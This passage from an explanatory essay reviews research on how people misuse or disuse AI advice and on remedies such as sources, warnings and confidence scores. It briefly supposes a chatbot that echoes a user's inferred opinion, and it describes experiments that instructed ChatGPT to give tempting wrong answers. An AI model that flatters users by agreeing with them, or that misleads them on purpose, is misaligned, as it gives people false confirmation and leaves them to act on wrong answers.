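
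One group saw little more than the profile, the prediction and the name of the university whose computer scientists had supposedly built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of that and more, including charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates. The information was accurate but didn't reveal the rule.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed more of its mistakes, 89.3% compared with 75.3%. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. The study had only 83 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The added material may also matter less to people who use a model every day.

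A relevant cue, such as a model's accuracy, can mislead. The model was 93.7% accurate, which sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. An accuracy score is hard to judge without knowing how accurate a trivial method would be on the same cases.

### Expecting an AI that does hard things to do easy ones

People's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, so we can infer a lot about a person's other abilities from one impressive answer. The same inference is much less safe with a language model, because the tasks it fails at aren't always the ones people find hard.

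In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, GPT-5 rarely made false statements when it defended a right answer, but about half of the conversations with such statements involved the same simple calculation. The question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. GPT-5 repeatedly put the height of Mount Everest at around 0.15 millimetres on this scale, when it would be about 0.04. Someone impressed by GPT-5's grasp of physics would have little reason to check its division.

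In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed, across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways that software could learn to predict, but models did not always succeed where people expected them to. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

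A better model can leave people worse off because they give it more to do. Suppose a bookkeeper has 100 tasks, and a right answer saves her £10 while a wrong one costs her £100. She sees a weak model fail at something simple, so she gives it only the 20 easiest tasks. It gets 19 right, and she gains £90 overall. She is impressed when a stronger model solves a difficult problem, so she gives it all 100 tasks. It gets 90 right, which saves her £900, but the 10 mistakes cost her £1,000, leaving her £100 worse off than if she had used neither model. If a mistake cost only £20, she would gain £700 with the stronger model and £170 with the weak one.

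Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, and one that got 98 tasks right would gain the bookkeeper £780. The problem can return if she then gives it harder or more consequential work. People can also make the opposite error, as when someone sees a chatbot make a silly mistake and stops using it for difficult tasks it does well.

### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

If the trainee and the AI have both read the same press release, the AI's agreement adds no new support. People often overlook this. Economists documented the error, called correlation neglect, before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a doctor who counts her patient's test results twice because she doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes them into account.

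Suppose the trainee starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, and such a press release is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds are then 3 to 1, so she should be 75% confident. The AI has read only the same press release, so it also reports 75%. If she treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by three again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%, when she should still be 75% confident.

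That extra confidence could lead her to skip a check she ought to make. Say a check costs £5 and catches 80% of errors. At 75% confidence, it is worth making when a mistake would cost more than £25. At 90% confidence, she would think it worth making only when a mistake would cost more than £62.50.

Double-counting can also reverse her verdict. Suppose she phones a witness who denies the claim, and the denial is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Her odds that the claim is true are now 3 to 4, or 43%, so she marks it false. Then she sees the AI's verdict, counts it as new evidence and gets odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. She changes her verdict to true, although she has learned nothing since the phone call. In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compared the effect to an echo chamber, since an AI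 that repeats what a person thinks strengthens the belief without adding evidence.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same team worked out when this leaves someone less accurate than she would be with no AI at all. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and let β be the weight she gives to the AI, where 1 means that she applies no discount to what it tells her. If she is completely unaware of the overlap, a weak enough AI will make her less accurate whenever

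λ > 1 − β/2

At full weight, this happens when she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If she has 90% of it, for example, the AI does harm when its evidence is less than 80% as informative as her own. At half weight, this happens only when she has more than three-quarters of the AI's evidence. Some distrust therefore protects people who double-count, but it also makes them lose useful information when the AI has evidence they lack.

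The risk is probably greatest for experts. In the model, if an AI draws its evidence at random from all the evidence relevant to a subject, its expected overlap with a person equals the share of that evidence the person already has. Someone who knows 80% of it will, on average, already have 80% of the AI's evidence, however capable the AI is.

The team also applied the model to data from an existing experiment, in which people answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. People gave the AI a weight of about 0.285, and at that weight double-counting does harm only if the overlap is above about 86%. No such harm occurred, and AI help raised people's accuracy from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but the overlap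 was too small to show how much they allowed for it.

The theory explains how agreement could mislead people, but this experiment gives no example of such harm. The harm is more likely when a person and an AI read the same documents. In an extreme case, a chatbot would infer the user's opinion from the wording of her question and repeat it, so its agreement would give her no additional evidence that she was right.

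The experiment does support another finding of Jones and colleagues, that how much people relied on the AI had little to do with how good it was. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time by itself and Llama 79%, yet people treated the two nearly the same. They gave both too little weight overall, whereas most of the students followed even a useless adviser when they were unsure.

### When people question an answer

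In experiments, people have to decide whether to accept an answer, but in ordinary use they can carry on without deciding. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. An AI classified each user's reply. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these, for example by asking for a source or offering a correction. In the rest, they continued without visible doubt, though some may have checked the answer elsewhere.

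The answers gave people little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts, official reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. In a small audit, the software that counted these appeals was right about two-thirds of the time. Even after an adjustment for these errors, appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. The real gap may be smaller, because the saved conversations had lost some sources that users could originally see. A phrase such as "according to the official notice" makes an answer sound well supported, but readers need the notice itself to check the answer, and they often don't have it.

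The wording of an answer did little to predict whether the user would question it. Users questioned answers that hedged or appealed to authority slightly more often, so such phrases didn't simply silence doubt. The subject and the type of request predicted questioning somewhat better, but still weakly.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14% of the conversations about technical help, compared with 5% of those about writing. Part of the reason may be that someone whose program won't run knows at once that something is wrong, while someone reading a plausible but wrong paragraph about medieval Poland gets no such signal.

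Biswas and Lin didn't know which answers were wrong, so they couldn't tell whether those were the answers people questioned. The 28.7% could include many challenges to correct answers, and the other 71.3% could include many errors that nobody caught. Even questioning a wrong answer may not help much if people ask only the chatbot that gave it, as one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did.

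## How do misuse and disuse arise, and how common are they?

People who misjudge an AI system tend to rely on it too much (misuse) or too little (disuse), but people also do both for other reasons. Parasuraman and Riley set out causes of each in 1997, when the automation in question was mostly autopilots and alarms. They distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse, and defined use as a person's own choice to switch a machine on or off. Trust, workload and risk affect that choice, but it is hard to predict what any one operator will do because people differ a lot and the factors interact.

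Parasuraman and Riley linked misuse to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Operators tend to watch a machine less carefully when they have a lot of other work, when it has run reliably for a long time, or when its display shows little about its state.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and even a good detector can produce many of them. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99% of real failures and in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If 1 check in 1,000 involves a real failure, then 100,000 checks will include 100 failures, and the alarm will catch 99 of them. It will also sound in 999 of the other checks, so about 10 of every 11 alarms will be false. Designers cause this problem when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the failure is. Ignoring the alarm may still be a mistake, because a failure is about 90 times more likely than usual when the alarm sounds,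 and looking may take only a few seconds.

Abuse by designers and managers can promote both misuse and disuse. A hospital might buy a tool that reads scans and tell its radiologists to approve 200 results an hour. The radiologists may then accept wrong results without checking them, whatever they think of the tool.

The simplest explanation is that people misuse a system because they overestimate it and disuse it because they underestimate it. If that fully explained both errors, people's reliance would change only when their beliefs about the system changed.

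### Accepting wrong answers

A good way to test this account for misuse is to run experiments that deliberately make an AI give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

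In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could open ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the other half, with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%.

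Participants who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with ChatGPT got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. These figures include puzzles where they never opened the chat. Participants with ChatGPT were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, and getting more wrong answers from the AI did not detectably lower their confidence.

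Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step but stays in charge of the problem. Automation bias, an older and narrower term, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

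The experiment measured which answers people adopted, not how carefully they examined them, so someone who thought hard about a wrong answer and still found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Many people would also have given the tempting answer without help. On puzzles where the chat was wrong, people opened it and took its answer about 42% of the time, but their accuracy was only about 14 points lower than that of people working alone. This suggests that about two-thirds of those who took the wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

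The results give the simple account some support. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But they answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the AI so often.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

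In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask it. Across the conditions where nothing was at stake, people correctly answered 27.5% of the questions without AI and 9.2% with it. They must have abandoned some right answers of their own, since wrongly answering questions they would otherwise have skipped could not have lowered the number they got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available.

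These figures show how readily people accept errors, but not how much AI harms them in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the advice to be wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible use of a good tool. Newer models often got most of the questions right, although all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest one. If the model had given correct answers, fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement.

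In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and declining to answer cost nothing. When the researchers reminded people of this before every question, those with access to AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 among people with no money at stake. Their accuracy was 16%, compared with 11%. The payments gave no information about how good the AI was, so the simple account can't easily explain why they relied on it less. Some of the reliance probably came from not bothering to think. Even so, people who could ask the AI and had money at stake lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while similar people without AI lost about 3 cents.

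In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for accuracy and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. People still followed most of the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, up from 20%, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

This kind of misuse predates chatbots. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an automated diagnostic aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

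### Rejecting right answers

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the opposite error, which they named algorithm aversion. In their five experiments, people chose whether to be paid based on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. After seeing a model and a human forecaster make the same mistake, people lost confidence in the model faster. This fits the simple account, because people came to underestimate the model and then avoided it.

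Since then, much of the evidence on disuse has come from comparing how well people perform with AI to how well the AI performs alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the people alone or the AI alone. It covered experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the comparisons.

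In one example from Vaccaro and colleagues, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and people advised by the AI reached 69%. The advised group would have gained four points by accepting all the AI's advice, so they relied on it less than its accuracy supported. In another part of the same research, which used photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at seeing when to trust the AI. If so, the people judging hotel reviews fell short because they couldn't tell which advice to reject, not because they thought poorly of the AI in general.

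Even with better AI, people and AI together still do worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by about a third of one. That shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation in the earlier review, from 2024, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it has grown.

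Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included a score for the AI working alone, so the evidence for the shortfall comes from a small part of the research. Comparing a team with the higher of the person's and the AI's scores also makes the team look slightly worse than it is when the two are about equally good, because chance helps decide which scores higher. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* raises another doubt about the 2024 result, because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

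Doctors show a similar shortfall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes two later randomised trials, one from 2026, in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources. Neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

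In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions, saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by always accepting its answer.

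The doctors were at first wrong and the AI right in 171 decisions, and in 61 of these they did not adopt its answer. They were at first right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions, and in 17 of these they gave up their own answer. They also changed six answers that both they and the AI had got right. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have gained 67 right answers and lost the 31 that they had correctly kept.

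The same cue led the doctors to trust the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. They adopted 77% of the AI's right answers when they thought at least one cited source supported the answer, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 cases when none did.

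Some experts do better with AI than either does alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents. People and AI often found the questions hard in different ways, so each could make up for the other's gaps. The teams missed right AI answers in 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%. But when one of their two AI teammates agreed with a wrong first answer, they rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court judgments entered against defendants who had not responded to a claim. People working with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

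These results suggest that whether someone accepts an answer depends on how good they think they are, as well as how good they think the system is. A doctor might correctly believe that an AI is right 87% of the time but think her own accuracy is 90% when it is really 71%. She would then reject much of its good advice without underestimating the AI. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, the strongest teams were especially likely to stick with a wrong first answer when an AI agreed with it.

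### How often each error happens

Rates of misuse and disuse vary so much between experiments that an average would mean little.

| Experiment | Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the AI's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles, people who had opened the chat | 80% | 7% |
| Xu and colleagues, questions on which the AI had low confidence | 61% | 23% |
| Chanda and colleagues, doctors | 35% | 36% |
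| Berger and colleagues, ten pooled datasets | 20% | 66% |

The last two rows count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and only one of the two was right. Shaw and Nave counted every puzzle on which someone opened the chat, including those where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway, which makes acceptance look higher.

Part of the difference may come from whether people answer before they see the AI's answer. Those who do have something to defend, and in the last two rows they often wrongly kept their own answer. People who ask a chatbot before forming a view, as Shaw and Nave's participants could, have less reason to resist. That would make misuse more common in daily life than in experiments where people answer first. But the order can't explain everything, because most people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had already answered and still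 usually switched after a conversation with the AI.

The rates also don't show how often each kind of error can occur. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones at almost the same rate, but they made the first error 61 times and the second 17 times because the AI was right in most disagreements. As systems improve, rejecting right answers will probably become the more common error even if people's habits don't change. Accepting wrong answers can still do more harm in total if each such error is serious enough.

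Misuse and disuse are much harder to measure in everyday use, where nobody knows how many answers are wrong. Experimenters can count both because they choose the questions, but they often choose ones the AI gets wrong, so their results don't show that people are misled by most of the answers they get from a chatbot.

### Reasons other than misjudgement

People with an accurate view of a system may still rely on it more than is good for the result when time is short, because accepting an answer unchecked is faster. This can be sensible. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the people had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they got 33% of puzzles right, compared with 47% for people with no limit. People who used ChatGPT often got about 42% right under the limit and 50% without it, although ChatGPT was wrong about half the time. The AI therefore added about nine percentage points for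 people under the limit and about three for the others, though this comparison is rough because people chose how often to use it. The time limit did not detectably change how often people opened the chat or followed its wrong answers.

Effort and pay have a similar effect. The film experiments show that a few cents can make people think for themselves more often. At work, people may gain little from checking, like the employee whose company bears the cost of her errors.

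Liability can lead to either misuse or disuse. A doctor who expects a court to ask why she ignored a warning may act on warnings she believes are false. A solicitor who must sign a document may refuse a good AI draft, because he would take the blame for an error and get no credit for the hours saved. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an older finding that people rely less on automated aids when others hold them accountable for accuracy.

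An employer can also force staff to rely on a tool by ordering them to use it and setting targets that leave no time to check it, even if they know exactly how often it fails. Parasuraman and Riley call this abuse, and training the staff to judge the tool better would do little about it. None of the experiments above put anyone under legal liability or an employer's orders, so it is hard to say how much either contributes to misuse and disuse.

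Refusing to use an accurate system can also be reasonable. A patient may not want to tell a chatbot about an HIV diagnosis because she doesn't know who will see the conversation. She needs privacy, so if the chatbot can't guarantee it, the chatbot isn't trustworthy for her, and her refusal isn't disuse.

People may also refuse AI help to keep a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them, whereas calculators and search engines had not reduced learning. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI got worse at diagnosis without it. A trainee may work through cases alone, even if they score lower today, so that they can catch the AI's errors later.

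A test of accuracy alone would count both refusals as disuse. Something similar can happen in studies of experts. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google, 2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 invented patients, then saw an AI's plan and revised their own. The share of plans that followed a standard medical reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The weakest of the seven Google models tested scored 71.6% on a larger set of similar cases, so the AI alone would probably have scored higher than the doctors who used it.

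Some of that gap may reflect the doctors' good judgement. Doctors have to consider cost and the length of a visit, while an AI can list every test and referral without doing so, and the scoring penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests. More than half of the cases also came from hospital or specialist medicine, outside the doctors' routine work. On those specialist cases, where they had most to gain, the doctors kept their first plan only 7.5% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ordinary clinic cases.

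### Misuse or bad luck?

Accepting a wrong answer from an AI system isn't necessarily misuse. It depends on whether the system is accurate enough on questions of that kind, given the stakes and the person's alternatives.

Checking the answer to her £2,000 tax question would cost the freelancer £5, so she could accept it unchecked if her chatbot were right more than about 99.7% of the time. If it is right 99.8% of the time and she gets the one wrong answer in 500, she loses £2,000 through bad luck. If it is right 95% of the time and she skips the check, she misuses it, even if the answer turns out to be right.

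Whether her reliance was justified is a separate matter, which depends on her evidence.

| | Her evidence supports relying on it | Her evidence does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system is good enough for this kind of question | Justified. A wrong answer is bad luck | Not justified, but not misuse |
| The system is not good enough | Justified, but still misuse, as with the accountant | Not justified, and misuse |

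Whether reliance counts as misuse depends on how one describes the kind of question. Step 3.5 Flash might be good on films in general but very bad on the colour of a uniform. However, if the description covers only one question, relying on any wrong answer counts as misuse. A sensible limit is to use only features that someone could know before learning whether the answer is right. This allows "visual details that people seldom write about" but excludes "questions this model gets wrong". Relying on the model for those film details was therefore misuse. It is less clear whether it was unjustified, since nobody had told the participants that the AI was bad at such questions, and chatbots answer most questions about famous films correctly.

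Whether reliance is misuse also depends on how well the person would do without the AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, ChatGPT was right about half the time. In the third, people with no money at stake and no feedback solved 42% of puzzles alone and 50% with the AI available, so relying on it helped them on average, though it also led them into errors. People who were paid and got feedback solved 64% alone and 63% with the same AI. For them, accepting all its answers would have been misuse, because they could do better by thinking. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would have found over-reliance in both groups and missed that the AI helped one of them on average.

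### A ship and a train

The 1995 grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See use as an example of misuse, shows how Parasuraman and Riley's causes work in practice. A cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose, so the system began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. It indicated the change with a few small letters on a display. The crew kept trusting the position it gave, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

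The crew made an error of omission, since they noticed no alarm and did nothing. GPS had a good record, so they had reason to think it was usually right. But another receiver on the bridge used a different signal and would have shown the error in seconds. With more than 1,000 people on board, such a quick check was worth making however good the record was, so relying on GPS alone was both misuse and unjustified.

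Disuse can do far more harm than it did in Lee and See's paper mills. In January 1987 a set of Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Baltimore and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. A whistle was meant to warn the crew of restrictive signals, but investigators found that someone had muffled it with tape. They mainly blamed the crew, who had been smoking marijuana. Whoever taped the whistle may not have thought it inaccurate, since people also silence alarms because they are loud and go off all day.

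## What has been shown to improve users' judgement of AI output?

Most research on helping people judge AI leaves the system's accuracy alone and changes what people see beside an answer, how long they must wait before accepting it, or what they learn about the system beforehand. These changes are similar to a clearer display, which might have saved the *Royal Majesty*, whose crew overlooked a few small letters, but would not have helped a train crew whose whistle someone had taped.

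As with the trainee fact-checker, users can score higher because their trust has shifted, even if their judgement hasn't improved. The test of each remedy is therefore whether it widens the gap between how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the explanations that chatbots commonly give. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

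One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working out an answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace, which is what most chatbot companies show their users. The other two groups read an explanation that a second model had written afterwards. One of these groups got only arguments that the answer was right, and the other got arguments for and against it.

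| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The explanation in favour of the answer made people accept more right answers and, to a lesser extent, more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their figures, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers is the same for the full reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The two-sided version would be preferable when accepting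 a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, and the trace would be preferable in the opposite case. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

Two-sided arguments seemed to help people who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, 64% of judgements were correct when they saw both sides, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. Among those who said they already knew the solution, 62% were correct with both sides and 80% with the answer alone. These subgroups were small, but it makes sense that a list of objections would unsettle someone who had the right answer.

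People were poor judges of whether an explanation helped them assess an answer. They rated explanations in favour of the answer as helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of those judgements were correct.

Showing users more of how a system reached its conclusion can also raise their trust without improving their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

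When people could see that the parts agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing that the parts disagreed did not change their behaviour. Written explanations also led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often, and they raised accuracy, as one would expect when the advice is right three times in four. In ordinary use, agreement between two kinds of evidence may well be a sign of accuracy, so these people may have applied a sensible rule in a setting where it didn't work. Their indifference to disagreement is harder to excuse, since that is when checking the advice would usually help.

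### Sources and checking tools

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle AI errors. In these experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The paper distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to check, from explanations, which can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

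The wildlife-article experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. It had 54 people in each group, and the reported averages imply these acceptance rates.

| What people could check against | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| The three most relevant paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
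| An AI-written explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

The gap is about 65 points with either the full article or the paragraphs, and about 38 with the explanation. The paragraphs only made people slightly more suspicious of every answer. For longer answers, such as a list of threats to a species, people judged most accurately with the full article, probably because three paragraphs can leave out part of what the answer covers.

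People who read the explanations missed more than half of the errors and felt no less sure of their judgements than other participants. They also rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people who had the full article, although the answers were the same.

A checking tool can only help people who use it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people put a question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It always gave wrong information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. One group saw a small icon warning of possible errors, a second could press a button that checked the answer against evidence, a third had to press the button before going on, and a fourth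 had no help.

The icon alone had no effect. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. They were also less likely to accept the false claims. Part of that difference may come from who chose to check, since someone who already doubts that ginger cures cancer has more reason to press the button. Because the assistant was never right, a tool that made people doubt everything would have done just as well, and the experiment can't show whether checking would have preserved trust in correct answers.

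### Warnings and added friction

The simplest remedy is a line of text reminding people that the system makes mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a line with two more elaborate interventions in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave an answer, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common.

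One group saw only the advice. A second saw the advice and was asked in a note to verify the information. A third saw the advice with the words the model had generated with the least confidence highlighted in red. The fourth saw the reasoning without the conclusion and had to work out the last step themselves. The table includes only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving at least halfway towards it, and good advice is advice that would have improved the estimate.

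| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Note asking people to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

All three interventions reduced the share of bad advice that people followed, but in most cases they also reduced the share of good advice they followed. On the jars, leaving out the conclusion removed the gap between the two shares. Only the note on the logic questions clearly widened the gap, and this was the only one of Bo and colleagues' twelve such comparisons to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With that many comparisons, one could easily pass by chance.

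Whether it helps to make users more cautious about all advice depends on how accurate the AI is. On the logic questions, highlighting made people follow less of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. Out of 100 disagreements in which the AI is right 50 times, people would correctly follow or reject the advice 55 times without highlighting and 57 times with it. If the AI were right 80 times and people behaved in the same way, highlighting would lower the number of correct choices from about 62 to 54. An intervention that seems harmless in a laboratory test with a poor AI could therefore lead to worse decisions with a good one.

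People became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice, at least on the logic questions. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It also made the advice take longer to read, with little benefit.

Other evidence for general warnings is weak. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues themselves expect a fixed note to lose its effect as people get used to it, as hospital staff get used to frequent false alarms.

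Putting money at stake makes people more careful with AI advice, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. In one of the film experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically wherever it was available. Financial stakes raised the number of right answers only among people who saw the advice, so they must have disregarded more of it. But the advice was nearly always wrong, so distrusting all of it would have had the same effect as thinking carefully about it.

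### Confidence scores and practice

A warning applies equally to every answer, but a confidence score can vary between answers, which in principle lets people choose when to rely on the system. Suppose an AI that identifies cities from photographs is right 85% of the time on half of the photographs and 55% on the other half, while the person using it is right 60% of the time on both. If she always follows the AI, she gets 70% right. If its confidence scores match its accuracy, she can follow it on the first half and use her own judgement on the second, and she gets 72.5% right. But if every score is ten points too high, the AI will appear to be 65% accurate on the second half, so she will follow it there too and get 70% right.

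Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 70% for one group of 42 people, 80% for another (overconfident) and 60% for a third (underconfident). Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised that the confidence scores were wrong.

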